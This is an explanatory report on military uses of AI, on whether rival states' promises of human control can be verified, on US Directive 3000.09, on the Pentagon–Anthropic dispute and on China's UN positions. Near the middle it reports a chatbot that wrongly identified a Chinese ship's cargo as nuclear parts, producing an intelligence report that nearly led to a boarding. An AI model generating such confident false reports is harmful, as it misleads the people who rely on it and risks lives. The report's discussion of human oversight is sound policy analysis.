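# Trust in Rival States' Military AI Policies and the Problem of Verifying Restraint

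## What limits on military AI are at issue, and what would verifying them mean?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, guide weapons, sort intelligence and plan operations. Several governments say they limit these uses, most often by promising that people will stay in charge of decisions to kill. American officials, including Navy leaders, say their own forces will keep such limits but doubt that China, Russia and others will. Officials in Beijing and Moscow have to judge American promises too, and may well start by assuming that their own forces will keep such limits and American forces will not.

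### What armed forces use AI for

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026 may have been one. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the drone carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had flown fully autonomously. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could intervene in flight, but weaker evidence that the drone selected its own target, since someone could have set the target before launch.

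A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a human to approve. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI this way to target artillery. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) cites a Georgetown University case study that rated the corps's AI-assisted targeting as efficient as that of the best unit in recent American history.

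Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have spread quickly through the Pentagon. GenAI.mil, its central platform for these models, went from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Most of this use is presumably office work, but some is military planning. A new Navy strategy also calls for running the models aboard warships, where they must keep working when communications fail.

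Nuclear command and control is the set of people, sensors, links and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. AI could be used well before a launch order, for example in software that analyzes early-warning data and alerts officers to incoming missiles. In 2024 the White House addressed this by barring government agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by an Army lawyer, cites the rule and argues that the phrase "in the loop" is no longer useful.

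### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine starts attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop them. With the human out of the loop, the machine attacks without anyone approving the attacks or watching to stop them.

A warship's missile defences show how little may separate these arrangements, since the ship, its guns and its radar are the same in each. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis, which combines radar, computers and weapons, as a total weapon system "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets at once. Incoming missiles may leave a crew only seconds to react, so designers allow such defences to run with less involvement from the crew. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*,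 a training text for sailors, describes another system, the Ship Self-Defense System, whose software merges the readings of several sensors into a single track for each target and ranks the threats. The system then either shows operators a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the incoming missile or launches decoys by itself. When it only makes a recommendation, the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, an operator who watches the display and can call a halt is on the loop, but is in practice out of it if the engagement ends before anyone can react.

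Such a ship also meets the definition of an autonomous weapon when it is in automatic mode. Asking when a navy lets its autonomous weapons run, and against what targets, is therefore more informative than asking whether it has any.

The labels are also ambiguous because they depend on which task counts as the loop. DiNapoli illustrates this with a car's adaptive cruise control. A driver who switches it on and steers is in the loop if the loop is driving as a whole, but only on the loop if it is speed control. Likewise, a captain who orders automatic mode as missiles approach has made a decision about the battle but not about any particular missile, so two honest governments could describe the same ship differently.

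A person can be in the loop and still have no real influence. The US Army's C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, requires an operator to certify the target and then fires hundreds of rounds. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who described the job as pressing a button to give authorisation, near the limit of human reaction time. Decision-support systems can have a similar effect. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how software that filters and ranks the options before anyone sees them turns the person from a decision-maker into a supervisor. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional human rights commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

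A state can truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop for every attack and still leave most of the decision to the system. Anyone checking that promise would want to know what the person saw, how long they had to decide, and whether they ever refused.

### What a state can limit, and in what form

A restraint is a limit that a state says it puts on its own military use of AI. Limits that a supplier tries to impose are not restraints in this sense. When Anthropic's chief executive objected to the use of the company's Claude model on classified military networks, the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract, according to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*. In that dispute, the state had made no promise that a rival could hold it to.

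Restraints come in four main forms:

- **Internal policy.** A government instructs its own forces. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, is of this kind. The government that issued it can rewrite it.
- **Public declaration.** One state announces a limit to the world without waiting for others. In 1991 the American president announced that some nuclear weapons would come off alert, and the Soviet Union answered with similar steps eight days later.
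- **Political pledge.** Several states adopt a text together, without legal force.
- **Treaty.** The text binds its parties in law once it enters into force.

Treaties carry the most legal weight of the commitments on this list, but legal weight does not make a commitment verifiable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty, has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it. The Stockholm Document of 1986 was only a political commitment about military exercises in Europe, yet it gave participants the right to inspections that the host state could not refuse.

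What matters more for checking is the object of the limit.

| What the state limits | An example | What an outsider might observe |
|---|---|---|
| A capability: what it builds or owns | No weapons able to choose their own targets | Tests, factories and captured hardware, but rarely the software |
| A deployment: what it places with its forces, and where | No such weapons aboard ships in a certain sea | Ships, aircraft and launchers, but not the programs they run |
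| A use: when and against what it may attack | Automatic fire at missiles only, never at crewed vessels | Wreckage and damage afterwards, but not who or what chose the target |
| A procedure: what people must do before an attack | An officer approves every strike | Almost nothing, unless the state opens its records or somebody leaks them |

Most promises about human control belong in the bottom row. A satellite can photograph a destroyer but not the setting of its self-defence system. The Zaporizhzhia drone is a partial exception because the absence of human control seems to have left a physical trace, though the Ukrainians learned of it only after people had died.

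### What verification involves

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping a commitment, without relying on its word alone. The standard official definition is similar. A panel of sixteen government experts, including officials from the United States, Russia and China, agreed by consensus that verification involves collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. Their report, published by the United Nations (2007), applies this to "treaties, agreements and commitments", so a political pledge on AI would qualify.

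The process has five steps, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 followed fairly closely. *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), a handbook of arms-control terms, gives the details.

1. **A stated rule.** The United States and the Soviet Union would eliminate an entire class of land-based missiles.
2. **A baseline declaration.** Each side reported what it had, and inspectors visited to confirm the figures.
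3. **Collection of evidence.** Inspectors confirmed the elimination of the missiles, checked that former bases had closed, and kept a permanent watch on the traffic at one production plant in each country for up to 13 years.
4. **A judgment on compliance.** This belongs to the states themselves, even where an international body gathers and analyses the data.
5. **A response.** The treaty set up a commission in which the two sides could raise complaints. Under arms agreements generally, a state that gets no satisfaction may take the matter to the UN Security Council or, in the last resort, suspend its own participation.

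A state can gather some of the evidence in step three without another state's permission or help by using national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty of 1972 relied on them, and each side agreed not to interfere with the other's or hide things from them. On-site inspections reveal much more, but the host has to let the inspectors in. States may also not use their right to demand an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" at short notice, but as of 2021 no state had requested one.

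States have never settled how good the evidence has to be. Tulliu and Schmalberger distinguish a strict standard, under which verification must catch any deviation in time, from a looser one, under which it need only catch cheating large enough to be threatening. The strict standard requires much more intrusion. The UN panel leaned towards the looser one, recommending that states be able to detect a breach before it threatens the agreement's core security purpose.

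Suppose the rule is "a person approves every attack". Somebody would have to define approval, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" would not work because an inspector cannot measure what is appropriate. The baseline would be a list of the weapons able to fire without approval, including every ship with an automatic mode. The evidence would have to cover particular attacks, perhaps through protected records of who authorised what, and when. Judgment and response could work much as they did for missiles. Evidence is the weak point because, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the older treaties relied on physical measurements that trained experts could validate independently, and AI has nothing equivalent yet.

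### What verification is not

Trust is a judgment about what another state will do. Verification supplies evidence about what it has done, which can support or undermine that judgment. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observes that people routinely combine the two, as when a railway expects most passengers to buy tickets but still carries out checks. It adds that more trust means less need for verification. That is true, but it is little help to rivals, who need verification most and are least inclined to give each other the access it requires.

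Transparency means releasing information, whether or not anyone can check it. Since the early 1990s, the UN Register of Conventional Arms has invited states to report their yearly imports and exports of tanks, warships and other major weapons. Nobody inspects the reports, but one state's declared exports can be roughly checked against another's declared imports. This would not work for software a state writes for itself, because there is no second state to report the transfer.

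Confidence-building measures, such as notifications and hotlines, lower the risk of misreading without proving compliance. The direct link between the White House and the Kremlin, set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, gave neither side a way to check whether the other was keeping a promise, but it was still well worth having. Confidence-building and verification sometimes overlap, as in the Stockholm inspections, which count as both.

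A government's oversight of its own forces is also distinct from international verification. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform. A foreign government can learn from such a report but cannot rely on the next one being as frank. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same distinction because the potential cheat in an international agreement is a sophisticated state with ample resources.

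Verification is easily confused with testing, partly because engineers also use "verifying" to mean checking that a system works. A test shows whether a weapon does what its owner wants, while verification between states concerns whether the owner is doing what it promised. A drone that hits exactly the targets its makers intended may still break a pledge of human approval. An unreliable drone may keep that pledge if its operator approves every shot. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in 2026 that people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". American testers could give him that confidence about an American weapon without giving a Chinese admiral any reason to share it.

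## Why do US Navy leaders and other American officials trust their own country's limits?

Adm. Samuel Paparo, who leads US Indo-Pacific Command and would direct American forces in a war with China, expressed both parts of the American view, support for human control and distrust of rivals' restraint, on a panel in December 2025. In Reagan National Defense Forum's *Deterrence by Design* (2025), a rough transcript of the session, he advises, "Don't lose human agency over the offensive operations," and later warns that potential adversaries "have no guardrails".

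Paparo saw doubt about rivals as a reason to limit American forces less. He worried that the United States would hold back while its adversaries used all the computing power AI offers. He wanted human accountability so that American forces could use that power too, and he expected them to accept "a little bit more legal risk to reduce our physical risk".

### What other officials have said

Other Navy leaders have talked more about speed than about limits. Adm. Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations and the service's most senior officer, said in February 2026 that he was "100% 'all ahead flank' on AI", using the term for a ship's maximum speed. DefenseScoop's *Navy CNO is 'all ahead flank' on AI* reports that he counted targeting among AI's uses and imagined software that would help a sailor spot an incoming missile among thousands of contacts, then recommend a weapon to stop it. FedTech's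 *WEST 2026* (2026) reports that he also shared the defence secretary's wish to do this quickly.

Caudle has been more general about limits. In written answers before his 2025 confirmation, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Admiral Daryl L. Caudle, USN*, he promised that his advice on using force would be consistent with the Constitution and with domestic and international law. He was discussing force in general, not AI, and made no comparison with China.

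Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, has also talked about winning. In July 2026 he said a new strategy would let the Navy and Marine Corps "out-learn and out-fight any adversary", according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). In October he announced that a carrier group had deployed with an uncrewed vessel and remarked, "Imagine having more guns out there." Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* notes that the Navy had not disclosed the vessel or its payload, so Cao's remark is better evidence of ambition than of what the vessel carries.

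Two vice admirals came closer to stating a limit. In April 2023, Scott Conn said of uncrewed systems that "we must ensure obedience is embedded". Konrad (2023) reported the remark in *US Navy Admiral Says AI Warships 'Must Obey'*, and it was Konrad, not Conn, who asked whether adversaries would be so careful. In April 2026, Mike Vernazza, who commands Naval Information Forces, described AI that would recommend courses of action at the Navy's operations centres. Taylor (2026) reported in *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* that Vernazza expected it to augment the commander's ability to make hard decisions "at the speed of war".

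Adm. Frank Bradley, a Navy officer and the special operations commander, made the firmest promise. "There will always be a human in the loop of that delivery of violence," he said on 19 May 2026. White and Schogol (2026), in *AI in special operations will always have 'a human in the loop'*, report that his command tests AI tools before deploying them and, by his account, does not let computers order or carry out lethal actions. Yet AP reported that Bradley could also see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit. The two statements are compatible if a person still approves each target the software picks.

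None of this is a promise to avoid autonomous weapons. Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in April 2026 that these weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do", according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026).

One reason officials have given for expecting worse of rivals is culture. The Decoder reported that in 2023 Lt. Gen. Richard Moore, then a deputy chief of staff of the Air Force, said America was a "Judeo-Christian society" and had a moral compass, adding, "Not everybody does." He later conceded that such values might not be unique to America, but said he did not expect them from any potential adversary.

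Culture is a poor basis for this prediction, because a government may keep control of its weapons for reasons unrelated to ethics. Mark Metcalf, a retired US naval officer who lectures at the University of Virginia, suggested that China might do so because the Communist Party could lose control of a weapon run by an algorithm.

Retired Lt. Gen. Ross Coffman, a former deputy head of US Army Futures Command, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aimed to replace humans with AI and that the US military did not. His example was a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement, though he named no particular system.

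Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on the same panel as Paparo that the adversary "has no rules on this, none". He was talking about AI agents that break into computer networks, so the remark is weak evidence about weapons that kill.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main written American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 text sets conditions on how the armed forces design, test, approve and use weapons with autonomous functions, but it does not ban any type of weapon.

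If the Navy wanted an uncrewed boat that would search for enemy warships and fire on them without human approval, the project would go through six stages under the 2023 text.

1. **Classification.** The boat would count as autonomous because it would choose its own targets. A homing missile that pursues only a target chosen by an operator would count as semi-autonomous and would need no senior review.
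2. **Design.** The boat would have to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It would also have to keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and break off or ask for instructions if it could not.
3. **First senior review.** Before formal development, three officials would have to approve the project: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Lawyers would give a preliminary opinion. Michael, who believes that adversaries have no rules in cyberspace, holds one of these three posts.
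4. **Testing.** Engineers would check the hardware and software, then try the boat in realistic conditions, including against an opponent who adapts.
5. **Second senior review.** Before the Navy could field the boat, the under secretary for acquisition would join the policy under secretary and the vice chairman in deciding whether to approve it. Lawyers would review it again.
6. **Use.** Anyone who ordered or operated the boat would have to follow the law of war, the safety rules for the weapon and the rules of engagement.

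Several kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt from the senior reviews. The most important for the Navy are operator-supervised defences that protect a crewed ship from sudden or massed attacks and target objects such as missiles, not people. The automatic modes of the ship defences described earlier are exempt for this reason. Paparo's rule of thumb, that machines should have more control in defence and humans more in attack, is therefore close to the written policy.

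The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. A war with China would presumably qualify, so the extra approvals would be easiest to drop when the military was most tempted to use autonomous weapons.

The directive does not demand a human in the loop because "appropriate" judgment can come well before an attack. American diplomats explained at UN talks in 2018 that human judgment means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A captain who turns on a ship's automatic defences, knowing what they will fire at, could meet this standard without approving any of the shots. An admiral who sent the hypothetical boat into an area containing only enemy warships could also meet it.

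This makes Bradley's assurance stricter than the directive behind it. He may well mean what he says about special operations, but his successor could abandon the practice without breaking the directive. Retired Lt. Gen. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the process of finding and striking targets and AI controlling it. He then said the standard that matters is appropriate human judgment. These are different tests, because the directive lets senior officials approve a weapon that controls the whole process.

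Coffman's example is less of a contrast than he suggests, for the same reason. The United States does not ban guns that fire at movement as a category, so an American company could propose one. If it fired at people, it would need both senior reviews, and the reviewers might well reject it. The difference from a Chinese or Russian gun would be who had to approve it and on what terms.

The directive also has a limited scope. It does not cover cyber capabilities, so it would not be the American rule that Michael found the other side lacked. It also excludes mines, which Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, cited to Task & Purpose as an old example of a weapon that cannot tell friend from foe. Because the directive governs weapons, it does not apply to chatbots and other decision-support systems.

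### The case for confidence

American officials have better grounds for confidence than Moore's appeal to culture, including the military's self-interest. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told AP that the public underestimates how cautiously the US military approaches new technology. She said commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly fire, civilian deaths and wrongly identified targets. They therefore have a practical reason, apart from any moral one, to avoid autonomous weapons that often hit the wrong target.

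This argument also applies to Chinese and Russian commanders, at least when it is about friendly fire. It also gives no reason to keep a human involved once a machine makes fewer mistakes.

Navy crews have used automatic ship defences for more than four decades and have procedures for deciding when to turn them on. Caudle's remark that present systems are already "pretty good" at picking out an incoming missile is based on that experience. But the experience is mostly with fast objects approaching a ship, usually over open water, and it is a poor guide to searching for targets on a crowded coast.

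Keeping a person in the loop limits what a machine can do, but it does not guarantee a better decision. In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes, equipped with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. A person made the decision to fire. The Navy's investigators found that the ship's system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending.

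Accountability is perhaps the best argument for this trust. An American officer who orders an unlawful attack can face a court-martial. Congress controls military spending and questions the officials responsible for it. Defense One reports that lawmakers have asked the Pentagon whether it used AI in a deadly strike on an Iranian school in the opening hours of the 2026 war. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

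Courts matter less on the battlefield, since American judges rarely review choices of targets in war, but lawsuits can still reveal information. After the Iran war, a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the public details of how American forces had used AI against Iranian targets. Through such disclosures and the work of auditors and reporters, much of the evidence against trusting American limits comes from American institutions. Officials can fairly count this in the system's favour, but exposing failures is not the same as preventing them, and there were several in 2026.

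### Speed as policy

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI strategy meant to make the armed forces "AI-first". He promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" when he announced it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. In a speech that month, he told SpaceX employees that he wanted systems free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

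The strategy also treats the risks of moving too slowly as greater than the risks of "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system does what its makers and users intend. The Decoder reported that the Navy adopted the same trade-off in the strategy Cao signed in July. It is part of a "Wartime Approach" under which officials weigh risks as if the country were already at war. The Navy measures success partly by the average time between capturing new data and producing a military response. It also plans an AI War Council that would approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance.

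This ranking is hard to reconcile with Bradley's insistence that people must have confidence in what a weapon will do. That means confidence in its alignment, and the Navy has decided to accept less of it in return for speed. The decision may be sensible for software that drafts maintenance orders, one of the uses Caudle described, because an occasional bad draft does little harm. But the strategies also apply to operations, where a bad recommendation about a target does much more harm.

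Neither strategy repeals Directive 3000.09 or the law of war. But the Navy plans to "push risk determinations to the lowest level," whereas the directive requires some of the most senior officials in the Pentagon to approve the riskiest weapons. The Navy cannot delegate those approvals to lower-ranking officials by itself, but more junior officials may now decide how much risk to accept for everything the directive doesn't cover, including most decision-support systems.

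The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, provides the best evidence of what happens inside such projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's report of 14 October. Auditors surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. They asked about six "responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon set out in 2021, which include calls for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

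Most of the project teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people. As of February, it had filled three of the posts and had little prospect of filling the rest.

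Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The survey does show that a written American principle can fail to reach the people building the systems. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the tenets were in a memo, "not a department instruction". Directive 3000.09 has more force than a memo, and the GAO's findings do not show that anyone has broken it.

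### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon had been using on classified networks, wanted to keep two restrictions on their use, one on fully autonomous weapons and one on mass surveillance inside the United States. In late February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to remove safeguards or lose the company's contract, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Amodei refused. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred other government contractors from working with it, and the White House ordered federal agencies to phase out its products.

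Hegseth argued that the Pentagon, rather than an AI company, should decide how the armed forces use AI, as long as the use is lawful. This position has some merit. Unlike a company's executives, elected leaders answer to voters for how the country fights. Commanders also need to know that a tool will not stop working during an operation because its supplier disapproves. Hegseth and President Donald Trump accused Anthropic of endangering national security.

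Anthropic was concerned that the government could use its technology without checks, in fully autonomous armed drones or surveillance able to track dissent. In court it argued that the Pentagon was illegally retaliating against it with a label meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. A federal judge temporarily blocked both the label and the ban in late March, and the government said it would appeal. By April Trump was saying that the company was "shaping up", and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly had access to Anthropic's new Mythos model. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, published in September, describes Anthropic as "briefly banned", which suggests that the ban had lapsed in practice, but the March injunction did not settle whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully.

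The dispute bears on trust because, if American policy already guaranteed a human in the loop, the Pentagon could have accepted the restriction on autonomous weapons without changing anything. Its refusal is consistent with Directive 3000.09, which allows fully autonomous weapons with senior approval. The refusal does not show that the Pentagon had plans for such a weapon using Claude, since a department may refuse on principle to let a supplier write its rules, even rules it intends to follow.

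OpenAI's experience partly supports this reading. Soon after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to provide models for classified networks and cited similar red lines, according to The Decoder. OpenAI relied on contractual and technical safeguards, whereas Anthropic had made firm policy demands. If those safeguards hold, which outsiders cannot easily check, the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's terms than to the limits themselves.

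### The ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a chatbot's mistake had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

According to Hindustan Times' summary of CNN's account, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Commanders planned to send armed personnel aboard the ship, and military planes were already in the air. They dropped the plan after officials learned that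 AI had generated the report, according to Engadget. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had almost started a war.

People were in the loop throughout. An analyst asked the question and sent the report, and commanders acted on it. Any of them could have stopped the error, but the finished document looked like any other intelligence report, so its readers had less reason to question it. Directive 3000.09 did not apply because no autonomous weapon was involved.

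People caught the mistake before anyone boarded the ship, which is real evidence for human control. But they seem to have caught it late, and not through a dependable procedure. Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

The incident also weakens the reassurance Bradley drew from testing. The intelligence on the manifest came from Special Operations Command Pacific, which belongs to Bradley's command and operates under Paparo's. CNN could not establish whether the analyst had used a government chatbot or a commercial one. The command's tests before deployment may never have covered a commercial chatbot, and if the chatbot was an official tool, the tests did not prevent a serious error. Either way, an honest promise to keep a human in the loop would have done little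 to help the crew of the Chinese ship.

### Law, policy and assurance

American limits differ in how firmly they bind the people who make them.

| Limit | Status | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military targets and avoid excessive harm to civilians | Law, under treaties and custom | No single government |
| Report to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons and on changes to Directive 3000.09 | Law, by statute | Congress and the president |
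| Senior review and "appropriate levels of human judgment" under Directive 3000.09 | Policy | The Pentagon's leaders |
| Legal review of every new weapon | Policy | The Pentagon's leaders |
| The "responsible AI" tenets of 2021 | Policy, in a memo | The Pentagon's leaders |
| A human in the loop for every use of lethal force | Assurance | Whoever holds the command |

Legal review of weapons is a matter of US policy rather than a treaty obligation, because the United States never joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires it. American forces have conducted these reviews for decades anyway, so they are a fairly reliable limit. But a reviewer asks whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and the law of war does not require a person to approve each attack. An autonomous weapon that could reliably tell warships from ferries might well pass.

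The promise officials make most readily is that a human will approve every lethal decision. Neither the legal duties in the table nor the directive requires this, so it has the least support of their promises. American forces may still follow this practice in most operations. Officials who trust it are relying on habit, professional caution and the character of current commanders, all of which can change faster than a statute can.

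Some people outside the government want Congress to write firmer rules. In the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (22 October 2026), Allison McManus urged lawmakers to put limits into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets much of military policy. Congress could make the senior reviews a legal requirement and narrow the grounds for waiving them. A defence secretary would then have to persuade Congress in public before dropping the reviews, instead of notifying it within 30 days afterwards.

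## What do China and Russia say and do about AI in weapons?

China and Russia have both told the United Nations that people must keep control of weapons that use AI, so the claim that they have no rules is wrong if it refers to their stated policies. American officials presumably mean that neither country will follow those policies, which is harder to check.

There are four kinds of evidence, and they differ greatly in quality. Statements to the UN are the weakest because a government can make them just as easily if it intends to ignore them. Doctrine is somewhat better because officers write it for their own forces, but it is mostly about how to win. Procurement shows what a military wants enough to pay for, but requests for targeting software rarely include who must approve an attack. Use in combat is the best evidence if someone can work out afterwards what the weapon did by itself. According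 to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information does not always establish how involved humans were in particular attacks.

### What China has promised

China set out its position on military AI in December 2021, and its later statements have mostly repeated it. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) states that weapons must be under human control and that countries must try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also calls on countries to treat humans as ultimately responsible, avoid prematurely using technology that may cause serious harm, and refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage".

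These are appeals to all countries, not orders to the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They also do not require a person to approve each attack. A warship's automatic missile defences would comply as long as someone aboard could switch them off.

China was more specific in 2022, at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features. The table applies them to the uncrewed boat imagined earlier, which would hunt enemy warships by itself.

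| Feature | What China means by it | Does the boat have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient lethal payload | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Yes, if everyone leaves it alone after launch |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop it once it has started | Only if it has no means of recall |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for warships |
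| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its functions beyond human expectations | No, unless it keeps learning at sea |

The ban would not cover the boat, because China limited it to weapons with all five features. China argued that autonomy at some steps of an attack does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, so a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences. This is a fair argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but it does not explain why the ban should cover a weapon that nobody can stop only if the weapon also kills at random and teaches itself new functions.

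The requirement that a weapon kill indiscriminately probably narrows China's proposed ban the most. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon that fires regardless of the target, so China would give up very little by accepting its own proposal.

Some weapons could also fit neither category. An acceptable weapon must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. If the boat had no radio link, it would fail this test without becoming unacceptable, and China did not explain what should happen to such a weapon. If the PLA followed the test for acceptable weapons, its rule would be stricter in one respect than the American directive, which allows human judgment to come well before an attack. But China also wanted each country to choose its own measures according to its national situation.

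*China's position on autonomous weapons* traces the five features to a definition that China proposed in 2018. During talks on the 2022 version, Canada questioned its emphasis on lethality, which could leave room for non-lethal weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, found that through the 2025 sessions China kept its test, which a weapon meets only if it has all five features. He argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the test leaves considerable room for weapons with a human merely on the loop.

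China's latest statements add emphasis but little detail. In a 2025 submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recommended a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk, but left each country to write rules that suit its own conditions. In an arms control white paper that November, the ministry promised that China would not join an AI arms race and said in the same sentence that China was advancing its "military intelligence", meaning its military use of AI.

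The clearest statement came from Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to the May 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. He said that humans must keep the final decision over weapons and that China opposed lethal "intelligent" weapons without human control, according to *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. His statement is about as firm as Adm. Bradley's assurance that a human will always be in the loop, and it has the same weakness, since neither man's successor has to keep to what he said.

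Meng also said that China would support a binding treaty when conditions were mature, but China has not yet had to accept one. In October 2026 it abstained when 163 states at the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. In The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". A month later, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, citing The Guardian, China was among the states that said they supported a new protocol or were ready to support one.

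### What the Chinese military wants to buy

Chinese doctrine treats information as the decisive element of modern war. The PLA plans to gather huge amounts of data, use AI to find weak points in an enemy's forces, such as sensors and command centres, and strike them to paralyse the enemy. Chinese leaders call this stage of modernisation "intelligentization". The plan gives commanders a strong reason to speed up decisions, as does the US Navy's new strategy, but outsiders cannot tell from a wish for speed who approves an attack.

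Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has produced the most detailed evidence of what the PLA wants. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find these requests in a larger set of procurement documents, and translated them with a language model. They then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals.

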